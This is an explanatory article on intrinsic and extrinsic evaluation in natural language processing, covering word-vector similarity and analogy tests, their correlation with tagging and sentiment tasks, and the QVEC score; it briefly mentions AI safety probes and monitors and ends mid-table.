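# Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation: from word embeddings to AI safety tools

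## What do "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" evaluation mean?

Intrinsic evaluation scores a component on its own, while extrinsic evaluation scores it by how well a larger task goes when the component is used. The terms come from natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language, but the distinction applies to any component whose value depends on what it does for a larger system. AI safety researchers now build many such components, including probes (simple classifiers that look for a property in a model's internal activity) and monitors (systems that read another model's output and flag problems).

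Word vectors are a good first case because researchers have scored them both ways for years. A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that stands for a word. A program learns these numbers from the words that tend to appear near that word in a large body of text. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new versions of GloVe, a widely used family of word vectors from 2014, and compared them with the originals. One test was a quiz of analogies like "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?", which a program answers by arithmetic on the vectors. With 50 numbers per word, the 2014 vectors got 46.2% of the questions right and the 2024 vectors got 45.5%, so the quiz alone gives no reason to switch to the new ones.

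Carlson and colleagues also used each set of vectors in a name tagger, a program that marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They trained and tested the tagger on news articles from 2023 and measured its F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of marked names that are right) with recall (the share of real names that the tagger found). F1 was 82.1 with the old vectors and 84.64 with the new ones. On CoNLL-03, an older test of newswire text, the scores were nearly equal, at 89.52 with the old vectors and 89.74 with the new ones.

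These results are consistent because the quiz relies on common words and grammatical patterns that hardly changed in ten years. It has no questions about newer words such as "covid", which have vectors only in the new set.

### Where the terms come from

Later authors mostly trace the terms to Karen Spärck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, and her colleague Julia Galliers. In their technical report *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) concluded that the field's evaluation methods needed much more development, in particular to allow for the tasks and settings in which systems work. The report grew into a book, usually dated 1996. A workshop summary of Spärck Jones's talk *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation* reproduces the book's definitions. A criterion is intrinsic if it concerns the system's "objective", meaning what the system itself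 is built to do. It is extrinsic if it concerns the system's "function", meaning its part in the purpose of its "set-up", which is the system together with the people and circumstances around it.

The words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" therefore described criteria first and tests only later. Spärck Jones already writes of intrinsic and extrinsic evaluations in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, a 1994 paper based on the technical report. For a generic system, one that its makers intend for many uses, she thought intrinsic evaluation was of limited value and called for extensive extrinsic tests in a variety of environments. Her argument would apply to word vectors, which are about as generic as a component can be.

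The usual textbook definition is a little looser. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, define an intrinsic evaluation as one that judges a system's output against preset norms, and an extrinsic evaluation as one that measures the output's effect on some outside task. Their example is a program that summarises documents. An intrinsic test assesses whether the summary reads fluently and covers the key ideas. An extrinsic test places the summary in search engine results and measures how quickly and accurately people can tell from it whether the document is worth opening.

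### Why intrinsic tests are attractive, and what they assume

Much of the appeal is money and time. For a typical intrinsic test, somebody writes an answer key once, and a program can then score any number of systems against it. An extrinsic test often needs people, whom the experimenter has to recruit, schedule and train, and Resnik and Lin put the number for a statistically sound result at dozens. Belz (2009), in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, adds that the bill comes round again in full with every new batch of systems. (Some extrinsic tests run without human subjects. The name tagger is one.)

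Intrinsic tests also let an experimenter isolate one part of a system and control its input, which a score for the whole system does not allow. For example, a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, often relies on another program to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. If the experimenter supplies hand-corrected labels instead, any remaining mistakes come from the parser. The experimenter can then add known amounts of error to the labels and measure how quickly the parser gets worse.

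An intrinsic score is useful only if it bears on something beyond itself. Spärck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, stated the hidden assumption that "better subtask performance delivers better task performance". An intrinsic score that stands in for an outcome we care about is a proxy score, and the outcome it should predict is its target.

Spärck Jones's advice was "Don't look at the system, look at its role", and her own example was speech recognition. Developers scored recognisers by word error rate, which counts the words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds. This is clearly the right measure for dictation, but it is less informative for other uses. A search engine for recordings normally discards word order and small words like "of" first, so many of the errors in the transcripts make no difference. Once the transcripts are fairly good, the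 search method matters far more than the recogniser. Similarly, when a traveller asks an automated service about flights and the recogniser catches only part of the request, a follow-up question can recover the rest. In the dialogue that Spärck Jones sketches, the traveller still gets the same information in the same number of turns.

Resnik and Lin give the more extreme case of search engines that take a query in one language and find documents in another. The translation component in some of these engines does little better than word-for-word substitution, which is poor by any human standard, but the engines work about as well as search within a single language. Documents and queries tend to contain several words for the same idea, and this repetition makes up for the bad translation. Someone who relied on an intrinsic test of the translation component would have wrongly expected the whole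 system to fail.

### The chain from score to purpose

Whether a test is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on which component is being evaluated. Bakarov (2018), in *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods*, lists name tagging among the extrinsic tests of word vectors. Krovetz, Deane and Madnani (2011), in *The Web is not a PERSON, Berners-Lee is not an ORGANIZATION*, call a tagger's accuracy an intrinsic score and complain that hardly anyone checks whether a better tagger improves the larger system around it. Both usages are correct, because the same F1 score is an extrinsic measure of the vectors and an intrinsic measure of the tagger.

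Under Spärck Jones and Galliers's definitions, what counts as intrinsic depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. If the system is a translation program, the quality of its translations is intrinsic, and how easily human editors can fix them is extrinsic. If the system is the program and its editors together, the intrinsic criterion becomes something like how fast they produce finished translations, and the extrinsic one is whether those translations are useful to, say, a researcher scanning foreign literature. In her 1994 paper, Spärck Jones even classes a trial with students as intrinsic. She imagines a program that teaches house design to architecture students, and an evaluation of whether they grasp planning concepts faster with it. Most people today would call that evaluation extrinsic, but the system being evaluated includes both the program and its students, and fast learning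 is that system's own objective.

It seems more useful to think of evaluations as a chain than as two categories. For the vectors, the chain might run from the analogy quiz, to the tagger's F1, to a search tool that uses the tagger, to an analyst who needs every article about a certain company. Resnik and Lin describe a similar chain for a component that extracts facts from sentences. One can score the component, then the search engine with and without it, then volunteers using the engine in a laboratory, and finally real users doing their own work. Each step is closer to the system's purpose but allows less experimental control.

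The link just after the tagger's F1 is weaker than it looks. Manning (2006), in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, shows that F1 penalises a near miss more than a complete miss. Given the words "Unless Karl Smith resigns", a tagger that marks "Unless Karl Smith" as a person has found the name but got its boundary wrong. F1 counts this as two errors, a false name and a missed one. A tagger that marks nothing makes only one error, the missed name. Manning argues that people would prefer the near miss in almost any real task, so F1 ranks the two errors in the wrong order, and tuning a tagger for F1 pushes it towards leaving doubtful names unmarked. When Manning sorted his own tagger's errors on CoNLL data, more than two thirds were near misses, in which the tagger had found the name but given it the wrong label, the wrong boundaries or both.

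Krovetz and colleagues ran into the problem further downstream, when they needed a tagger for a project on assessing vocabulary. Published accuracies for the available taggers ranged from 85 to 95%. On 425 million words of journals, newspapers and magazines, two leading taggers agreed on only 58% of the people, 37% of the places and 34% of the organisations. Some of the disagreement may reflect different conventions about what counts as a name, but the false positives and inconsistent labels were bad enough to hold up the project.

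### How to test the inference

Whether a proxy score predicts its target is something one can check. Take several systems, score each of them both ways, and see whether the two scores put them in the same order. The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which is 1 when the orders match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Here are five invented sets of word vectors:

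| System | Quiz, % right | Quiz rank | Tagger F1 | Tagger rank | Difference *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 1 | 84 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 68 | 2 | 88 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 61 | 3 | 86 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 55 | 4 | 81 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 40 | 5 | 79 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When there are no ties, the formula for *n* systems is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

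That is good enough for some purposes. The quiz correctly identifies the two worst systems, but it also ranks A first, and choosing A would lose four points of F1 compared with the best system. Among the top three systems alone, ρ is −0.5. The overall figure is high only because D and E do badly on both the quiz and tagging. Five systems are also very few. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 give a ρ of 0.7 or more, so a quiz with no connection to tagging would do this well about one time in nine.

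The same calculation works on real data. Carlson and colleagues report nine sets of vectors, which differ in year, source text and length. Ranking the nine by the analogy quiz and again by tagger F1 gives ρ of about 0.62 on the old CoNLL-03 newswire and about 0.17 on the 2023 news. Even the 0.62 depends heavily on two easy cases, the sets of 50-number vectors, which come last on both lists. Without them, it falls to about 0.21. Nine sets is also a small sample, and I would not put much weight on these figures alone, but they do show that a correlation is specific to the target and the range of systems compared.

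Belz reports a starker result from an experiment with 15 programs that generate language. Eight intrinsic measures agreed strongly with one another, but they had either no significant correlation or a negative one with three measures of how well people performed a task using the programs' output. Agreement among proxies is therefore poor evidence that any of them tracks the target. Belz also objects to the common habit of checking automatic scores only against human ratings of quality, because the ratings are a proxy too and this check can never show that they are wrong. Belz proposes testing the scoring method once against performance in use and then continuing to use it, which takes fairly little effort. The gap between 0.62 and 0.17 suggests that such a check may not fully carry over to new systems and new uses.

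### Reliability, validity and baselines

Poor reliability can cause a low correlation even when the proxy is good. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Lignos and Kamyab (2020) compared two programs that compute F1 for name taggers and found that they treat malformed label sequences differently, which makes one program's scores about 0.5 points higher on the CoNLL-03 test. That is more than twice the 0.22-point gap between the old and new 50-number vectors on the same test. The discrepancy matters little when everyone uses the same scoring program, but a reader comparing F1 scores from papers that used different programs could easily mistake it for progress.

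Validity is how far a measurement reflects what its users say it measures. A perfectly repeatable measurement can still be invalid. Belz cites an experiment in which doctors saw the same medical data as graphs and as written descriptions. The doctors rated the graphs more highly but made better diagnoses from the text. The ratings may have been a valid measure of which format doctors like, but they were not a valid measure of which format helps them diagnose.

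A baseline is a simple or deliberately uninformed method that a new method must beat. Spärck Jones gives word-for-word translation as an example, and distinguishes a baseline from a benchmark, which is the best that current systems can do. Without a baseline, even an extrinsic score is hard to interpret. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) reports an F1 of 88.3 on CoNLL-03 for a tagger that uses its vectors. The same tagger with only its standard hand-designed features, and no word vectors, scored 85.4, so the vectors added 2.9 points. With one older type of vector, the tagger scored 84.8, which is lower than with no vectors but would look decent without that baseline.

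## What did word analogy and word similarity tests measure?

Two intrinsic tests became standard for word vectors in the 2010s. The similarity test checks how well closeness between vectors matches people's judgements of which words are alike. The analogy test is the one on which the 2014 and 2024 GloVe vectors nearly tied. A good part of each score turned out to come from things other than word meaning, such as the wording of the raters' instructions or a rule about which answers to exclude, although researchers often treat both scores as measures of how much meaning a set of vectors captures.

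### How word2vec learns vectors

Many of these studies used word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. The program goes through a large body of text one word at a time and learns by predicting words. One version predicts the current word from the words around it, and the other, called skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the current one.

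The context window is the text on either side of a word that counts as "surrounding" it. Mikolov and colleagues set it to at most ten words on each side. At each position, the program draws a random number from 1 to 10 and uses that many words on each side, so it always uses adjacent words and uses a word ten places away about one time in ten.

In skip-gram, each word has one vector for its role as the current word and another for its role as a neighbour. The model's probability of finding neighbour c near word w is

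p(c | w) = exp(c · w) / Σ exp(v · w),

where the sum runs over the neighbour vectors v of the whole vocabulary. The dot product c · w multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts the numbers so that neighbours that really occur get higher probabilities. Nothing in the procedure refers to meaning. But "coffee" and "tea" both turn up near "drink" and "hot", so training pulls their vectors towards the same neighbour vectors, and therefore towards each other.

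The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 1) and (3, 2), it is 11 / (√10 × √13), or about 0.965.

### The similarity test

The best-known similarity test, WordSim-353, is a list of 353 word pairs with average human ratings from 0 to 10. "Money" and "cash" have 9.15, "lad" and "brother" 4.46, and "stock" and "jaguar" 0.92. To score a set of vectors, an experimenter computes the cosine for every pair, ranks the pairs by cosine and again by human rating, and takes Spearman's ρ between the two rankings. (The items in the ranking are word pairs here, not competing systems.)

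The ratings depend heavily on what the raters thought "similar" meant. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, point out that the WordSim-353 instructions defined 0 as "totally unrelated" and 10 as "VERY closely related", and told raters to count opposites as similar. "Coffee" and "cup" received a higher rating than "car" and "train", although coffee and cups are only associated, meaning that they tend to occur together, while cars and trains are similar, meaning that they are the same kind of thing. Vectors that correctly place "coffee" far from "cup" therefore score lower on WordSim-353.

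Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to separate similarity from association. They took 900 of its 999 pairs from an experiment in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind, so these pairs all have some association, and added 99 pairs with none. They recruited 500 raters, showed them that "cup" and "mug" are similar while "car" and "tyre" are only related, and had them rate similarity alone. "Leave" and "enter" rank 89th of the 999 pairs for association but 841st for similarity, while "attention" and "awareness" rank 895th for association and 58th for similarity.

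In a second experiment, Hill and colleagues isolated the effect of the instructions by having 100 new people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions. The mean rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Earlier researchers had sorted the pairs into subsets by hand. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.73 on the subset of similar and unrelated pairs, but at only 0.38 on the subset that left out the similar pairs and kept the merely associated ones.

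The choice of list also changed how good the vectors looked. On WordSim-353, one published model had already reached a correlation of ρ = 0.71 with the average human rating, so the problem seemed nearly solved. Two raters agreed with each other at 0.61 on average, but a single rater agreed with the average of the others at 0.76, which is a fairer comparison because the model was also scored against an average. On SimLex-999, raters agreed with each other at 0.67, while the models that Hill and colleagues tried scored between 0.10 and 0.41. The models did even worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs, roughly as one would expect of vectors that come from co-occurrence, since words like "coffee" and "cup" share many sentences without being similar in meaning.

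SimLex-999 is not necessarily the better test for every purpose. Hill and colleagues suggest that similarity matters more for building a thesaurus or translating, and association matters more for sorting articles by topic. In *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) go further and question whether there is any one kind of similarity that all vectors should capture. If a program learns its vectors while learning to label parts of speech, it may well put "cat" and "man" close together because both are nouns. That would make sense for that task but would lower the program's score on either list.

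Faruqui and colleagues also found problems that better instructions would not fix. The lists had no standard split into tuning and test sets. Researchers who adjusted their settings to raise the score were therefore tuning on the test itself, and could end up with vectors that fit the list and little else. Splitting the lists is awkward because they are short. The ten that Faruqui and colleagues survey average about 781 pairs, and the smallest has 30.

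Short lists also make small differences meaningless, and papers consistently left out significance tests. By the usual approximation, a ρ of 0.7 on 30 pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.85. On 353 pairs the range is about 0.64 to 0.75. Comparing two models on the same list can be somewhat more precise than these ranges suggest, because both models are scored on the same odd pairs, but it needs a test that accounts for how closely the models agree with each other. Faruqui and colleagues report that Pushpendre Rastogi and colleagues applied such a test in 2015 and found that improvements claimed on the small lists were not significant.

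Word frequency also distorts similarity scores. Common words get more training updates and so have longer vectors. Cosine ignores length, but the directions of the vectors also partly reflect frequency. In another 2015 study that Faruqui and colleagues cite, Tobias Schnabel and colleagues looked at the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each word. For a word of frequency rank r, the average rank of its neighbours was about 1,000 × r^0.17, or roughly 2,200 for the 100th most common word and 4,800 for the 10,000th. Common words thus tend to have more common neighbours, and part of the cosine between two words reflects how common they are, regardless of their meaning.

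Faruqui and colleagues recommended comparing word vectors on real language tasks until someone finds a better intrinsic test, partly because similarity scores had not correlated strongly with results on those tasks.

### The analogy test and its exclusion rule

An analogy question has the form a : a* :: b : ?, as in "man is to woman as king is to what?". Mikolov and colleagues answer it by computing

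b + a* − a

and returning the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. The difference a* − a is called the offset. If "woman" differs from "man" in the same way that "queen" differs from "king", then adding the offset to "king" should land near "queen". A further rule, which Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis, removes the three question words from the possible answers.

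Mikolov and colleagues' test set has 8,869 questions about meaning and facts, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. They made the questions by combining word pairs, so a list of 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. An answer counts as correct only if it is the exact expected word out of the entire vocabulary, so random guessing scores practically zero and an accuracy of 60% looks impressive. They believed, but did not claim to have shown, that the vectors' usefulness in some applications should rise with this accuracy.

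The exclusion rule can change the answer. Suppose that each vector has only two numbers, "king" is (3, 1), "queen" is (3, 2), and "woman" minus "man" is (0, 0.3). The formula gives (3, 1) + (0, 0.3) = (3, 1.3). The cosine of this point with "queen" is 11.6 / (√10.69 × √13), or 0.984. Its cosine with "king" is 10.3 / (√10.69 × √10), or 0.996. "King" is therefore nearer, and the formula returns "queen" only because the rule excludes "king".

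The offset points in the right direction, raising the cosine with "queen" from 0.965 to 0.984, but it is too small. It would have to exceed about (0, 0.47) for "queen" to rank first while "king" is still a candidate. Once "king" is excluded, the offset's size hardly matters. Even an offset of zero would give the same answer, provided that "queen" is the nearest neighbour of "king".

### What else earns points

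Real vectors behave much like the example. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, trained skip-gram vectors on web text and Wikipedia and ran the Mikolov questions without the exclusion rule. The nearest word was b 93% of the time and a* another 5%. Linzen grants that a person would also rule out the question words, but objects that once a programmer builds this rule into the solver, a correct answer is no longer clear evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

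Linzen tested how much the offset contributes by comparing the formula with baselines that leave out part of the question. The simplest ignores a and a* and returns the nearest neighbour of b. It got 70% of plurals right, because the nearest word to "banana" tends to be "bananas". Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the answer, got 45% of plurals right. The baselines did badly on superlatives, so high scores there are better evidence of a consistent offset.

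Linzen repeated the comparison on vectors with three different context windows:

| Words in window, each side | Accuracy of the formula | Accuracy of b's nearest neighbour | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The vectors with the two-word window have the lowest accuracy but the largest gain. Someone choosing by raw accuracy would have ranked the vectors with the best evidence of consistent offsets last. The averages also hide differences in the vectors' strengths. The two-word window did better on verb forms like "decrease" and "decreases" (70% against 44% for the ten-word window), and the ten-word window did better on matching cities to states (68% against 42%).

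Linzen also reversed the questions. Going from "Athens" to "Greece" instead of from "Greece" to "Athens" only changes the sign of the offset, so a pure test of offsets should give about the same accuracy in both directions. Accuracy fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals and from 69% to 17% for American cities, though many cities share a state, so their offsets are not expected to match exactly. Across the categories, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which does not use the offset.

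Some algebra by Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, helps to explain these results. When all vectors have length 1, the word x that is closest to b + a* − a is also the word that maximises

cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a).

The analogy test is therefore a combination of three similarity tests, and any one of the three terms can swamp the others. Levy and Goldberg give the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?". They use long vectors that they built directly from counts of neighbouring words, with no neural training:

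| Candidate | Cosine with England | Cosine with Baghdad | Cosine with London | Sum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.206 | 0.038 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, because Iraq and England are both countries. But these similarities are so small that Mosul's closeness to Baghdad outweighs the difference when the similarities are added. Levy and Goldberg instead multiply the two similarities that should be high and divide by the one that should be low (plus 0.001, to avoid dividing by zero), which gives Iraq.

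On the Mikolov questions, the product rule raised the accuracy of word2vec vectors from 62.7% to 66.7% and that of count vectors from 45.1% to 68.2%. Word2vec went from a wide lead to a narrow loss on the same questions with the same vectors, so at least some of its apparent advantage came from the scoring rule.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a harder and more balanced set of 98,000 questions, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which covers 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. They sorted the questions by the cosine similarity between b and the correct answer. With GloVe vectors, the standard formula answered 1.3% of questions correctly when this similarity was below 0.1, and 85.5% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9. Accuracy was 59.5% for inflections like "student" and "students", 26.3% for facts about the world, 10.2% for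 dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and 8.2% for derived words like "home" and "homeless". Without the exclusion rule, overall accuracy dropped from 26.1% to 6.0%.

The rule can also exclude the right answer. In "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the answer is "white", which the solver can't give because it is one of the question words.

Rogers and colleagues conclude that the score mostly shows whether a set of vectors happens to put words linked by the relations the test's makers picked close together. A word has hundreds of relations, and its synonyms, opposites and plurals cannot all be its nearest neighbours. That would not be desirable in general-purpose vectors either.

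Rogers and colleagues also tried a method that trains a classifier on examples of the answer class (female words, say) and then looks for a member of that class near b. Its accuracy also rose steeply with nearness, from 1.8% to 88.5% over the same range, so part of the effect is probably the difficulty of finding one distant word in a huge vocabulary. But the classifier scored 44.3% overall, compared with 26.1% for the offset formula, and its accuracy did not fall when the question words were allowed as answers. The vectors evidently held information about many relations that the formula failed to recover, so a low analogy score is weak evidence that the information is absent.

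### The case for real linear structure

Linzen also found evidence for the offset. A gain of 0.33 to 0.42 over the nearest neighbour is large, and with the five-word window the formula beat the baselines in every category. Levy and Goldberg's results also show that the offset's direction carries information about the relation once something else has narrowed the search. They scored candidates only by whether x − b points in the same direction as a* − a. Over the whole vocabulary, this method was only 14.5% accurate for word2vec, because it can find words that are female without being royal. On a different test that supplies the candidate pairs, it scored 44.8%, compared with 38.5% for the usual formula.

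There is also a good theoretical reason to expect such directions. Give each word a long vector with one entry for every context word c, equal to the pointwise mutual information (PMI),

PMI(w, c) = log [P(c | w) / P(c)],

which measures how much more often c occurs near w than it does in general. In the difference between "queen" and "king", P(c) cancels, leaving log [P(c | queen) / P(c | king)]. The two offsets are equal if these ratios match those for "woman" and "man". For example, if "she" is eight times as common near "woman" as near "man", it should be eight times as common near "queen" as near "king". For many context words, something like this is plausible.

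Short vectors show the same pattern to the extent that their dot products reproduce the PMI table. For such vectors, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) treats each half of an analogy as a transformation of one word into another, and proves that the linear relation holds, up to explicit error terms, when both halves share the same transformation. This fits Levy and Goldberg's finding that plain count vectors do about as well as word2vec. Training seems to preserve regularities that are already in the text.

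Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a mathematical model that explains why the linear pattern already appears in the few strongest components of the co-occurrence table, why taking logarithms of the table makes it clearer, and why it persists when experimenters remove all the word pairs of a relation, such as "king" and "queen", from the text. Because it persists after this removal, the pattern cannot come only from sentences that mention both words.

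Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, used a baseline and found that vector arithmetic was reliable mainly for clear-cut word endings and prefixes, male and female pairs, and named entities. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared vector offsets with people's judgements of how similar two relations are. Some relations fitted much better than others, and the geometry of vector spaces limited the fit.

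Word analogies can fail even when the relation looks regular. Rogers and colleagues held the pair "marry" and "remarry" fixed and tried ten example pairs with the same prefix, such as "tell" and "retell". Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". The other nine gave "marries", "marrying", "fiancée", "betrothed" or "eloped".

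## Did those tests predict how well word vectors worked in applications?

Similarity and analogy scores predicted results fairly well in some applications and hardly at all in others. They were least useful for tagging tasks, which depend largely on grammar, and more useful for tasks like deciding whether a film review is positive. The best-known negative result comes from Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*. They tested only tagging tasks, so the title is broader than the evidence.

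### Nine sets of vectors and three tagging tasks

Chiu and colleagues trained nine sets of skip-gram vectors on 3.8 billion words from Wikipedia and two other large text collections, changing only the context window, which ranged from 1 word on each side to 30. They scored each set on the usual similarity lists, then used it in a simple neural network that reads five words at a time. The network learned three tasks: labelling parts of speech, tagging names, and chunking, or dividing a sentence into short phrases such as "the old man".

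| Words in window, each side | WordSim-353 (ρ) | SimLex-999 (ρ) | Chunking F1 | Name tagging F1 | Part-of-speech accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 91.4 | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 90.5 | 84.8 | 96.7 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 88.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 86.9 | 84.0 | 95.6 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 86.0 | 83.7 | 95.3 |

As the window grew, scores rose on most of the similarity lists and fell on all three tasks. Chiu and colleagues ranked the nine sets of vectors by each measure and correlated the rankings. Six of the eight lists had negative correlations with every task. WordSim-353, for example, had correlations of −0.90 with chunking, −0.88 with part-of-speech tagging and −0.75 with name tagging. Of the other two lists, MTurk-771 had weak positive correlations, between 0.27 and 0.37, and SimLex-999 had strong ones, between 0.85 and 1.00.

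Choosing the vectors with the best WordSim-353 score would have meant using the 25-word window, which scored 4.5 points below the best set on chunking and a little over 1 point below it on each of the other two tasks. No set scored above 0.35 on SimLex-999, but choosing by that test would have given the best set for all three tasks, so a test can rank systems correctly even when they all do badly on it.

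Chiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the distinction between association and similarity. In their example sentence, "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a one-word window around "discovers" contains "scientist" and "star", and a noun on either side is typical of a verb. A wider window adds "telescope", which reflects the topic more than the grammar. Wide windows therefore group words by topic, which raises scores on most similarity lists but lowers them on SimLex-999, whose raters judged similarity alone. A tagger gains more from vectors that group "discovers" with other verbs.

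Chiu and colleagues checked this explanation on two subsets of WordSim-353. As the window grew from smallest to largest, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.65 on associated pairs and from 0.75 to 0.78 on similar pairs. The smaller rise on similar pairs fits the explanation, but if similarity alone explained the results, that score should have fallen, as the SimLex-999 score did.

### How far the result reaches

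These correlations come from just nine sets of word vectors, which differ only in window size. Most of the scores rise or fall fairly steadily as the window grows, and any two steady trends have a rank correlation near 1 or −1, however slight the trends are. The correlations therefore mostly reflect whether two scores move in the same direction. They can also change a lot when one set is left out. The correlation between MTurk-771 and chunking is 0.28 across all nine sets, but 0.83 without the one-word window.

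Chiu and colleagues also froze the vectors, so the network could not adjust them while it learned to tag. They did this to bring out the differences between the sets, even though it lowered accuracy somewhat. The earlier network they copied did adjust its vectors, which might repair some of the weaknesses of a poor set. The three tasks are also closely related. The study is good evidence against using WordSim-353 to choose a context window for a tagger, but it is much weaker evidence about vectors that differ in other ways, or about tasks that depend on topic.

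A year earlier, in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015) had compared vectors from six methods, all with 50 numbers per word. One method was CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, and another was C&W, an earlier neural method. The other four, including GloVe and the very crude random projection, compress a table of co-occurrence counts. Schnabel and colleagues scored all six on 14 intrinsic datasets and on two applications, finding noun phrases and sorting 50,000 film reviews into positive and negative.

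| Method | Average intrinsic score | Noun phrase F1 | Film review F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 58.6 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
| GloVe | 53.4 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| TSCCA | 44.2 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| C&W | 43.0 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| Hellinger PCA | 23.1 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projection | 16.2 | 93.90 | 62.95 |
| Baseline without word vectors | – | 93.78 | 88.90 |

The rank correlation (ρ) between the six methods' average intrinsic scores and their task results is about 0.06 for noun phrases and 0.94 for film reviews. On noun phrases, the program did nearly as well with no vectors, and only 0.22 points separate the best method from the worst, so there was little for an intrinsic score to predict. C&W's lead over every method except TSCCA was still statistically significant. On film reviews, the order by intrinsic score matched the order by task result almost exactly, but a classifier that simply counted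 words beat every set of vectors by 13 points or more, so the vectors were a poor choice for that task, at least in this form.

The intrinsic tests did not fully agree with each other either. Schnabel and colleagues showed people four words, three of them close neighbours in the vector space, and asked them to pick the one that didn't belong. The embedding method TSCCA came first on this test, although it had done significantly worse than CBOW when people compared the neighbours each method gave for a word and chose the most similar one.

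Schnabel and colleagues concluded that neither downstream performance nor an intrinsic score measures the general quality of word vectors. Bakarov reaches the same conclusion in his survey. A part-of-speech tagger needs vectors that place nouns near other nouns regardless of meaning, while other tasks need different properties, so no set of tasks yields one global score. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether an intrinsic test predicts usefulness without specifying the application.

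### A score built to track tasks

Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment*, tried to design an intrinsic score that would predict task results. Their score, QVEC, compares word vectors with a table built from text in which annotators had marked each noun and verb by hand with one of 41 broad categories of meaning. For each of 4,199 words, the table gives the share of uses that fall into each category. "Fish", for example, is an animal in 68% of its uses and a food in 16%, while "chicken" is an animal in 33% and a food in 67%.

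QVEC takes each position in the word vectors (the first number, the second number and so on) and correlates it, across all the words, with each of the 41 categories. It keeps the highest correlation for each position and adds these up:

QVEC = Σᵢ maxⱼ r(xᵢ, sⱼ),

where xᵢ holds the i-th number of every word's vector, sⱼ holds every word's value for category j, and a position with no positive correlation counts as zero. A position full of noise therefore costs a set of vectors very little. Tsvetkov and colleagues wanted this, because a classifier can learn to ignore a useless number but can't recover a missing one.

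The QVEC score grows with the length of the vectors, so it can only compare sets whose vectors have the same length. It also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating a whole set of vectors leaves every cosine unchanged, but it mixes the positions and so changes the score. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer, 2016) fixed both problems with QVEC-CCA, which finds the weighted sum of positions and the weighted sum of categories that correlate most strongly with each other. The paper also added two grammatical tasks, replacing the categories of meaning with parts of speech for these.

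The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, across 21 sets of vectors with 300 numbers per word:

| Intrinsic score | Topic of a post | Metaphor | Sentiment | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.46 | −0.38 | 0.68 |
| MEN | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
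| QVEC | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
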